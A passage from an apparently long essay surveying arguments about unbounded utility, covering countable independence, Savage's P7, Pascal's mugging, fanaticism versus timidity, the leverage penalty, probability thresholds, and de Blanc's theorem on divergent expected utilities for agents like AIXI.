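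Lin could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to keep A and sticking to that decision. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares her situation to that of Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller can be trusted to pay after reaching town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but people who can commit to paying do better. Russell and Isaacs regard this response as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only Lin's first choice. The response also weakens the case for ordinary Independence, since an agent that violates Independence can avoid exploitation in the same way.

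### The case for countable independence

Russell and Isaacs use Lin's losses to argue for a principle they call Countable Independence. It applies to two mixtures with the same probabilities. If each component of the first is at least as good as the corresponding component of the second, the first mixture must be at least as good as the second, and it must be better if any component with positive probability is better. Countable dominance is the special case in which every component is better.

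The St Petersburg game violates Countable Independence. The game is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Since the game is better than each of its prizes, the principle implies that it is better than itself.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting the finite principle apply equally to the infinite one. Learning something doesn't by itself leave an agent that satisfies the finite principle with a plan worse than an available alternative. By a theorem of I. J. Good, getting free information before choosing never makes the agent do worse on average. The agent is also willing to take advice from a friend who shares its goals and starting beliefs but knows more. These benefits don't seem to depend on whether the information comes from a finite list of possible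 answers. Before looking out of a window, for example, nobody has a finite list of what might be outside.

Countable Independence does not quite require utility to be bounded. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) proves a representation theorem for agents that satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Countable Independence but may violate Continuity. Each outcome has a sequence of bounded utilities, which can all be chosen between −1 and 1. The agent calculates the expected value of each entry in the sequence and prefers the lottery with the higher expected value at the first entry where the two lotteries differ.

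For example, suppose a visit to an aquarium is infinitely better than a visit to a park, with staying home as the baseline. The aquarium could have the utilities (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and home (0, 0). A 1 percent chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, is then worth (0.01, 0), which is better than a certain visit to the park. The chance of visiting the park matters only when comparing options with the same chance of visiting the aquarium.

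The sequences can be infinitely long, but any two different sequences must have a first entry at which they differ. An agent can therefore care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. But the agent cannot care infinitely more about each day's happiness than the previous day's, because a lottery with some chance of happiness on each day would then be better than any of its prizes, however fast the probabilities fell.

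Within a single entry, values can't keep doubling. If the baseline is 0 and the maximum is 1, an outcome worth 0.001 can double nine times, to 0.512, but not ten. Russell and Isaacs show that Countable Independence is equivalent to ordinary Independence plus a ban on such endless doubling, for lotteries as well as outcomes. They are not sure it is rational to obey Countable Independence, because the bound leads to odd trade-offs, such as preferring a chocolate bar today to a thousand years of happiness that begin far enough in the future.

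Ord would instead restrict the sure-thing principle, which holds that if one option is better given every possible answer to a question, it is better overall. He notes that an unplayed St Petersburg game is better than any outcome it could have, so the principle directly implies that the game is better than itself. He guesses that the principle shouldn't apply to gambles worth more than any of their outcomes. He also doubts that strange implications involving the St Petersburg game count much against any particular theory, because most theories have them.

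Ord's restriction explains what goes wrong in Lin's case, but it must be extended to cover the lottery that yields 1, −3, 9, −27, …, which is not worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. In that lottery, the conflict arises when the agent learns only which pair the outcome belongs to. Christiano replied that an agent who gives up the weak principle involved in that case may still assign numbers to options, but no longer maximises expected utility in any recognisable sense.

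### McGee's infinite series of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility is vulnerable to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets. The following bets, with stakes in units of utility, illustrate the idea. They depend on which flip of a fair coin is the first to land heads.

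| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 on flip 1 | 3 on flip 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 on flip 2 | 9 on flip 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 on flip 3 | 21 on flip 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 on flip 4 | 45 on flip 5 | 1/32 |

The series continues in the same way. Each bet pays slightly more than twice the amount at risk, and the agent is half as likely to win it as to lose it, so each has positive expected utility. But if the agent accepts them all, it always loses 1 unit overall. If the first heads comes on flip 3, for example, it wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third.

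The stakes must keep growing. If no gain or loss can exceed 1,000 units, the series must stop after the eighth bet, because the ninth would have to pay 1,533. The agent then has a chance of winning 765 units on flip 9 that no later bet offsets, and the set as a whole is favourable.

Russell and Isaacs do not base their own case on McGee's argument. When an agent has infinitely many strategies, each may be dominated by another, so choosing a dominated strategy isn't especially blameworthy. The bets above are similar. Accepting the first $k$ has an expected utility of $\frac12(1 - 2^{-k})$, so accepting one more would always be better. This reply is incomplete, though, because the agent could avoid the sure loss by refusing every bet. Lin's case is harder to dismiss, since she has only a few strategies and chooses a worse one over keeping her ticket for free.

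### Why Savage's axioms imply bounded utility

*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) identifies P7 as the axiom of Leonard Savage's theory that the St Petersburg game violates. Roughly, P7 requires that if an agent considers one option at least as good as every outcome that a second option could yield, the agent also considers the first option at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at least as bad" in place of "at least as good", and both versions also apply conditional on any event that the agent does not rule out. Savage recognised that the axiom conflicts with unbounded utility.

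If utility has no upper limit, Savage's agent must rank a St Petersburg game, since it ranks every assignment of outcomes to states.

The earlier argument from shortened games shows that the game is better than every prize. It uses P7 to establish that the full game is at least as good as a version that pays 0 after $n$ tails, because every later prize is more than 0.

Now suppose that someone raises the prize for heads on the first flip from 2 to 3. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that the new game is better than the original, because its prize is better if the first flip lands heads and the same otherwise. But the original game is better than every prize in the new game, so P7 implies that the original is at least as good as the new game, which contradicts the first result.

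Savage's P7 fails for any gamble worth more than each of its outcomes, so it is much less compelling for unbounded gambles than for bounded ones. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) shows that Savage's approach can work without bounding utility. His method uses truncation-continuity, a condition relating a gamble to versions of it with the extremes cut off. Agents can then rank gambles with normally distributed payoffs or any other payoffs with a finite mean.

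A later proposal, *Utility need not be bounded*, also revises the axioms. Every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms satisfies the revised ones, with the same probabilities and utilities, but the revised axioms also allow unbounded utility.

### Two tickets with the same chances

In another of Goodsell's examples, taken from the two-envelope paradox that Barry Nalebuff presented in 1989, two St Petersburg tickets use the same series of flips. The first ticket counts from the first flip, and the other counts from the second. Both tickets have the same chance of every prize, so they seem equally good.

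Suppose the agent learns that the second ticket will pay 16. The first ticket then pays 2 if the first flip was heads and 32 if it was tails, for an average of 17. In general, if the second ticket pays $2^n$, the first pays either 2 or $2^{n+1}$, for an average of $2^n + 1$. The first ticket is therefore one unit better whatever the second one pays. By the sure-thing principle for infinitely many cases, it is better overall.

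An agent with unbounded utility must therefore give up either that principle or Stochastic Equivalence, by which gambles with the same chances of the same utilities are equally good. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane give up Stochastic Equivalence and keep a principle they call Coherent Indifference. Roughly, if two gambles are equally good, gaining one and losing the other makes no difference.

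The games $Y$ and $Z$ in the previous section showed that these two principles conflict. Seidenfeld and colleagues hold that the agent must therefore prefer one of two gambles that give the same chances of the same outcomes.

Suppose an agent with this preference values the first ticket one unit more than the second, in line with the averages. It would then give up 0.9 units to have its ticket start counting one flip earlier. To move the start from flip 11 to flip 1, it would give up 9 units over ten steps, although the chance of winning each prize would never change.

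Goodsell finds much to like in this approach. A stronger form of Coherent Indifference would let him derive several principles that he otherwise has to assume. But he concludes that these advantages probably don't justify giving up Stochastic Equivalence.

### Goodsell's weaker theory

Goodsell instead gives up the infinite sure-thing principle. In his dissertation and in *Decision theory unbound* (2024), he develops a theory that retains Completeness, the ordinary sure-thing principle, stochastic dominance and expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes. He proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. Anyone who finds Lin's behaviour tolerable can therefore accept these principles and unbounded utility without contradiction.

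Goodsell also shows that his theory doesn't imply expected utility theory for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, even when their expected utility sums converge. The most natural argument for extending expected utility theory to such gambles uses the infinite sure-thing principle, which he rejects. Giving up that principle therefore weakens the case for expected utility theory even where the standard theory works well.

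The symmetry principles that Goodsell adds to this theory show what else it gives up. If multiplying every payoff by −2 also multiplies a gamble's value by −2, we can find the value $v$ of the alternating game with payoffs of −2, 4, −8 and so on. After tails on the first flip, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2, so

$$v = \tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(-2v) = -1 - v,$$

which gives $v = -1/2$. Pairing the outcomes earlier gave values of 0 and −1, and Goodsell's value lies halfway between them. But his theory also values each two-outcome pair at exactly 0, so it must accept that a mixture of lotteries worth 0 can be worth −1/2.

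A similar conflict arises for moral principles about groups of people. Goodsell considers Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances of existing and of each level of welfare. He proves that Anteriority conflicts with very modest principles of choice if there are infinitely many possible people.

To see how the conflict can arise, suppose there are separate groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on possible people, all of whom would be equally happy. In the first prospect, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip $n$, the group of $2^n$ people exists. In the second, a randomly chosen half of the next group exists instead, which is again $2^n$ people. The two people in the smallest group then also have a half chance of existing, decided by a separate coin.

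Each possible person has the same chance of existing in both prospects, so by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good. But the second prospect has the same chances of each population size as the first, plus a half chance of two more happy people. If more happy people are always better, the second prospect stochastically dominates the first. Goodsell rejects Anteriority for the same reason he rejects the infinite sure-thing principle, so he avoids any argument for unbounded utility that relies on Anteriority.

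## Pascal's mugging and very small chances of very large payoffs

The conflicts in the previous section come from gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Even when each gamble has only two outcomes and finite payoffs, an agent with unbounded utility makes choices that many people find unreasonable. In the best-known example, a stranger talks the agent out of its money just by promising enough in return.

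### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so $3\uparrow 3 = 3^3 = 27$. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so $3\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3^{3^3} = 3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower about 7.6 trillion threes high, and four give a number far larger still.

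The stranger is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to give the threat a probability low enough to make its expected harm small. Suppose the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. An exponential tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by this probability removes only a few million of them. Each further arrow lengthens the threat by one character, so if an agent doubts claims only according to how long they take to describe, its probability falls far more slowly than the threatened harm grows.

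Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would calculate such probabilities instead of laughing at the stranger. He had no solution, but he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance ($10^{-16}$) that the mugger has magic powers and would use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

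$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99,$$

so he hands over the wallet.

Being more doubtful would not have protected Pascal, because the mugger could have promised more. If Pascal had put the chance at 1 in $10^{30}$, the mugger could have promised $10^{32}$ days for the same expected gain. For any fixed probability $p$, a promise of more than $1/p$ days has an expected gain of more than one day.

Pascal is more careful earlier in the conversation. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. He is safe from ever larger promises only if the probability he assigns falls at least in proportion to the promise. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in the promise makes it one-fifth as likely to be true. Each extra zero then doubles the expected gain, so an offer worth a trillionth of the wallet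 becomes worth more than the wallet once the mugger adds 40 zeros.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that the stranger could just as easily kill people because the agent paid as because the agent refused, so the two possibilities cancel. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly, because with $10^{18}$ days at stake, paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving them by more than 1 in $10^{18}$.

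Every quantity in Pascal's calculation is finite. Refusing has an expected utility of 0 and paying has an expected utility of 99, so expected utility theory ranks paying above refusing. The complaint is that this ranking seems wrong. Philosophers call this pattern of preference fanaticism or recklessness. A fanatical agent would give up any sure good for any chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently large one. Its expected utilities can diverge only if it considers infinitely many possible payoffs at once, as it may have to if it takes every possible mugger seriously.

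### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

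| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | 0.5 |
| 6,904 | $10^{6904}$ | 0.001 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | less than $10^{-21}$ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. But someone who accepts 50,000 of them has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost certainly gives nothing.

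The argument also works with other numbers and without expected utility theory. Suppose that for any payoff $x$ with probability $p$, some larger payoff $y$ would more than compensate for a 0.1 percent reduction in $p$. If we start with $x$ for certain and keep making such trades, the probability eventually falls below any positive number we choose. It takes about 230,000 trades to reach $10^{-100}$. Each prospect in the series is better than the one before, so if betterness is transitive, a $10^{-100}$ chance of some enormous payoff is better than $x$ for certain.

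Every theory must therefore accept at least one of three things:

- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- Recklessness: a sufficiently large payoff makes any chance of it, however small, better than any given sure payoff.
- Intransitivity: each trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

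For an agent that maximises expected utility, recklessness means having no upper limit on utility, and timidity means having one. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't remove the choice between them. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a chance $p$ of a prize with utility $u$ counts for $r(p) \times u$, where the function $r$ represents the agent's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p^2$, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, and the devil can offset this by offering a prize with a million times as much utility.

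### The costs of each answer

A timid theory has to rule out some trade that looks good even on close inspection. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it to give a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.001 chance of saving 999 seems to make it much better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid theory implies that this is no better than the original raffle, it must also imply that at least one of the steps was not an improvement. It then gives more weight to one life at a probability of 0.001 than to a tenfold increase in the number saved at a probability of 0.099.

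Timidity also makes distant events matter in strange ways. Suppose that $n$ people exist in another galaxy with probability $p$, whatever we do. We can either create $N$ more people here exactly when those distant people exist, or create $n$ people here with a small probability $q$, in cases where the distant people don't exist. If $N$ is a trillion times $n$, and $p$ is more than a trillion times $q$, creating the $N$ people seems far better.

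If we count everyone, however, the choice is between $n + N$ people with probability $p$ and $n$ people with probability $p + q$. Creating the $N$ people gives up a tiny amount of probability for a far larger total. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory must sometimes refuse this exchange, even though we cannot affect the people in the other galaxy.

Recklessness causes problems too, including some from earlier sections. A reckless agent can construct a version of the St Petersburg game without calculating an expected utility. It chooses a payoff $x_1$ large enough that a half chance of it is better than some starting payoff $x_0$ for certain, then an $x_2$ large enough that a quarter chance of it is better than $x_1$ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives each $x_n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ is at least as good as a $2^{-n}$ chance of $x_n$ alone, which is better than $x_{n-1}$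 for certain. Since this holds for every $n$, the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. The ticket-swapping problem therefore applies to all reckless agents that accept transitivity and simple dominance.

Such an agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is unattainable. They can spend their resources on an excellent but finite utopia or on research into how to attain infinite value. If they are reckless, they are likely to spend nearly everything on the research, while becoming ever more confident that it will fail.

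An intransitive agent can accept all 50,000 trades and still prefer its original ticket to the last one. If the devil offers the original back for a small fee, the agent pays and can start the trades again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept intransitivity, but they think readers could reasonably become more confident in it, because their paper raises new problems only for the other two answers.

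Uncertainty about which theory is right may make an agent reckless anyway. Suppose its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and it prefers one option to another whenever every theory it takes seriously ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. If a theory on which each life saved adds 1 unit has a weight of one billionth, saving $N$ lives adds at least $N/10^9$ to the agent's utility, so that utility has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas note that someone could treat this as an objection to using expected utility theory to handle moral uncertainty.

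### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Its main example is a donor with \$2,000 who can prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research that has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in $10^{100}$, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, and he defends the same verdict when the number of lives is finite but large enough.

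Wilkinson starts with a version of the trading argument but concedes that someone might prefer to reject one of the trades. He then argues from scale. Suppose a donor would rather have a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some huge number of lives than save one life for certain, but would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than have the same chance of saving any number at all. Multiplying the lives in the first comparison by 1,000 reverses the donor's preference. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent, because each life should count the same however many others are at stake.

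The donor could avoid the reversal by holding that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than a sure gain, however small. But then, by the reasoning of the devil's trades, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no gain at the lower one is better than even a trivial gain at the higher one. Wilkinson considers this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability just as bad as the reversal. An advocate of bounded utility would reply that scale does matter, so this argument has little force for anyone who already accepts a limit on utility.

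Wilkinson's other arguments use background uncertainty, as Tarsney's defence of stochastic dominance does. Suppose someone cares about the total value in the world, including what happened in ancient Egypt, and thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving one life for certain. Suppose too that they would keep this ranking if they knew how much value Egypt had contributed, whatever the amount. Uncertainty about the amount can still change the ranking, because under some probability distributions the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one if its prize is large enough. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with a scale of at least a billion lives. An unfanatical agent's charitable choices therefore depend on its beliefs about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson admits that an agent may know enough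 about Egypt to rule out such a distribution.

He then replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know less about, and imagines that years of research could settle how much value it contained. The agent knows it will conclude that the risky option is no better, whatever the research shows. But until it does the research, stochastic dominance requires it to rank the risky option higher. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

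But the same objection applies to fanatics. A fanatic with a St Petersburg ticket also knows in advance that she will want to swap her prize for a new ticket. Wilkinson accepts transitivity and stochastic dominance, which together with fanaticism produce gambles of this kind. His argument shows that unfanatical agents can predictably change their minds, but not that fanaticism would prevent it.

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that always refusing fanatical gambles conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. The case for always accepting them needs more contentious premises. He suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should leave some of these choices unranked.

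The most common objection is that fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the objection, but they don't show that we should multiply the value of a prize by its probability when that probability is $10^{-100}$.

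The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once. Maximising expected value tends to work well over many repeated gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble as unlikely as the mugger's. Even if Pascal could accept a new offer every second for 80 years, he would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of receiving his reward. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life, but not for moral choices, because many people make moral choices and some of their gambles will succeed. For very small probabilities, this reply works only if there are enormous numbers of people. If $10^{26}$ people each took a separate gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance, the probability that any of them succeeded would be about $10^{-74}$. Wilkinson suggests that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, and his reply depends heavily on this when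 the chances are that small.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. If one person can decide the fate of $N$ others, only about one person in $N$ can be in that position. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of at most about $1/N$ to having that much influence.

This leverage penalty cancels the size of the promise. Suppose the agent would otherwise give the mugger's story a probability of $c$. With the penalty, the probability is $c/N$, so paying saves an expected

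$$\frac{c}{N} \times N = c$$

lives, however large $N$ is. If \$2,000 saves a life elsewhere, as in Wilkinson's example, five dollars saves 1/400 of a life. The agent should therefore refuse to pay unless $c$ is above 1/400. The penalty makes probability fall just fast enough to meet the condition that emerged from the St Petersburg game.

Yudkowsky explains the drawback in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is $10^{10^{100}}$, for five dollars. The agent gives this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps their fingers, and a giant silhouette appears. If this sight is $10^{20}$ times more likely when the stranger really has magic powers, the agent's probability rises by the same factor, but that removes only 20 zeros from a decimal with about $10^{100}$ of them. The agent must still believe that the offer is bogus.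 It must also dismiss well-designed experiments if they imply that humanity could have enough descendants.

The agent's actions can still respond to the evidence. If $c$ is one in a trillion, the expected number of lives saved by paying is one trillionth before the silhouette appears and 100 million afterwards. The agent would then pay immediately while remaining almost certain the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd, but saw no better option than combining the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

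Paul Christiano objected that the leverage penalty does not fit cases where an agent values a whole universe for something other than the number of people in it, such as its beauty. The argument for the penalty relies on many people being affected for each person who decides. But a great deal can be at stake in a beautiful universe even if hardly anyone lives there, so counting people gives no reason to think that influence over it is unlikely. The penalty also does not change the agent's beliefs about how much value exists regardless of what the agent does, so its expected utility could still be infinite.

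The penalty also does not solve the problem of the devil's trades, because their probabilities are stated, and an agent with unbounded utility that believed them would accept every trade. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken is nevertheless the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet. The post concedes that penalising large utilities would not eliminate every long-shot gamble.

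### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal to treat very small chances as zero also lets Pascal keep his wallet, provided the threshold is above 1 in 10 quadrillion. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a version of this approach in 2014, and Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 forum post, suggests that such probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but describes the cut-off as still somewhat arbitrary.

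The approach is a form of timidity. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, an agent that values every year equally accepts the devil's first 6,904 trades and refuses the next. It has still given up a guaranteed year of life for a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of a much longer life.

The verdicts also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100, and one of 200 equally likely tickets determines the payoff. Option A pays 10.01 units on the first ticket, 10.02 on the second, and so on up to 12.00 on the last. Option B always pays 1 unit. Each of A's payoffs has a probability of 1 in 200, so the agent ignores them all, values A at zero and chooses B. If we round A's payoffs to the nearest whole unit, the only outcomes are 10, 11 and 12, and each has a probability well above the threshold. The agent then values A at about 11 and chooses it.

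The agent chose B before the rounding, even though A pays at least ten times as much on every ticket. This choice violates dominance in a case with only finitely many outcomes, where ordinary expected utility theory works without difficulty.

Monton responds to such problems by using dominance reasoning to break ties. That works if, for example, one option pays nothing and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000 units and otherwise pays nothing. The discounting rule values both at zero, and dominance favours the second. In the example with 200 tickets there is no tie, so dominance would have to override the discounting rule. Even that is not enough if we change A to pay nothing on one ticket, because A then no longer dominates B and the agent chooses B again. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, dominance reasoning doesn't help when one option almost dominates another.

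Smith avoids the problem differently. According to Wilkinson, he prefers a threshold that varies between gambles and, when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, lies below the probability of the least likely one. The agent then ignores none of the 200 tickets and chooses A. But the agent also doesn't ignore the mugger's offer, which has only two outcomes. Smith was more concerned with the St Petersburg and Pasadena games, which have infinitely many outcomes.

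Smith argues that real agents have limited time and can't assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability zero must tolerate a small error $\varepsilon$. Wilkinson replies that the new rule, which lets agents ignore outcomes with probability below $\varepsilon$, would need a margin of error too. Agents could then ignore outcomes with probability below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually every outcome.

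Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version of the approach, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks each gamble's payoffs from worst to best, sets aside a small amount of probability at each end, and compares the expected values of what remains. The agent considers the extremes only to break ties. If we set aside 1 percent at each end, option A loses its two lowest and two highest tickets and is still worth about 11. Pascal still keeps his wallet, and splitting or rounding the payoffs hardly matters.

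The threshold itself remains a difficulty. A chance just below it of creating $10^{80}$ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. For any sure payoff, an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 also prefers a 0.000011 chance of some enormous payoff, which seems hardly less reckless than accepting a chance of 0.00001. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

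The agent must also decide whether to apply the threshold to single choices or to a series of them. Suppose it ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, and crossing a certain road carries a 1 in 200,000 risk of death. If it considers each crossing separately, it ignores the risk every time, but over 100,000 crossings its chance of dying is about 39 percent. It can avoid this by applying the threshold to its policy for a whole lifetime. Pascal would still keep his wallet under that approach, because even if he accepted an offer every second of his life, he would have only a 1 in 4 million chance of being paid.

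## Agents that give every computable world some probability

An agent that gives every computable world some probability has to consider every promise Pascal's mugger could make, including those nobody has made. If its utility is unbounded, even doing nothing can have an infinite or undefined expected utility. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

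### The universal prior and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting distribution of belief for an agent that assumes only that some computer program produces its observations. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. The universal prior of a string of data $x$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$. A program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so

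$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, this combines Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data. Bayes's rule then updates the probabilities as data arrive. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

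AIXI applies the same idea to worlds that respond to its actions. It gives each computable environment $\nu$ a weight, usually $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this expectation as an average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that even a program that runs forever and keeps revising its answers cannot always settle on AIXI's choices. It can, however, settle on a policy that comes within any chosen margin of the best.

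### Short programs for very good worlds

For every whole number $n$, suppose some program produces a world of utility $n^2$, for instance by simulating $n^2$ happy days. Most of the program is the same for every $n$. If this fixed part takes $C$ bits, the whole program takes about $C + \log_2 n$ bits, because it takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits to write $n$. The world's prior probability is then at least about $2^{-C}/n$, and its contribution to expected utility is

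$$\frac{2^{-C}}{n} \times n^2 = 2^{-C}\, n.$$

The contributions grow with $n$, so their sum is infinite. A long fixed part makes each contribution smaller, but the sum is still infinite. If the fixed part's length $C$ is 1,000 bits, the contributions exceed 1 once $n$ is greater than $2^{1000}$.

Encoding the number takes slightly more than $\log_2 n$ bits, because the program must also mark where the number ends. *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (Tadaki, 2008) gives an upper bound of about $2\log_2 \log_2 n$ extra bits. The contribution may therefore shrink to $2^{-C}\,n/(\log_2 n)^2$, which still grows without limit.

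An agent could avoid this particular series with a prior that falls much faster. Suppose it lists all programs from shortest to longest and gives the $i$-th program weight $2^{-i}$. A program of 20 bits comes after about a million shorter ones, so its weight is below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ instead of $2^{-20}$. The programs for utility $n^2$ now contribute almost nothing when $n$ is large. But a program that computes a tower of $n$ threes is only slightly longer than one that writes $n$, and for large $n$ the tower is far larger than the reciprocal of the program's weight.

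### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that no prior with a computable lower bound falls fast enough. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives an unknown environment a single input and cares about the output. He concluded that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to policies. The agent and its environment now take turns forever, with an action from the agent and then a perception from the environment. The theorem makes four assumptions:

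- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. It may also consider environments that no program can compute.
- There is a computable function $\rho$ that takes any program and returns a positive number. If the program defines an environment, this number is no larger than the environment's probability.
- Utility depends only on the agent's infinite sequence of perceptions.
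- Utility is computably unbounded from above. This means that some program can examine the beginning of a sequence and, in some cases, return a level of utility that every continuation is sure to reach. There is no upper limit on the levels it can return.

The universal prior satisfies the second assumption even though no program can compute it exactly. Any program for a world has a known length $\ell$, and the world's weight is at least $2^{-\ell}$. This bound doesn't require finding the world's shortest program, which may be impossible.

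By the theorem, under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined after any finite history that leaves utility computably unbounded.

The proof starts with a function that grows faster than any computable function. Given a numbering of all the programs that compute whole numbers, $B(n)$ is the largest output of the first $n$ programs, leaving out those that never finish. De Blanc compares this function to the Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence that grows too fast for any program to compute.

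For any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is greater than $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. Suppose this happened only finitely often. Then we could choose a constant $c$ so that $f(n) + c$ was greater than $B(n)$ for every $n$. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that outputs $f(m) + c$, where $m$ is its own number in the list. But $B(m)$ is at least as large as the output of program $m$, which is a contradiction.

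The next step turns numbers into worlds. For each program $k$, let $G(k)$ be an environment that works as follows:

1. It replays the perceptions that the agent has already had.
2. It runs program $k$ to get a number.
3. It searches for a string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility, and shows the agent this string.
4. It repeats one arbitrary perception forever.

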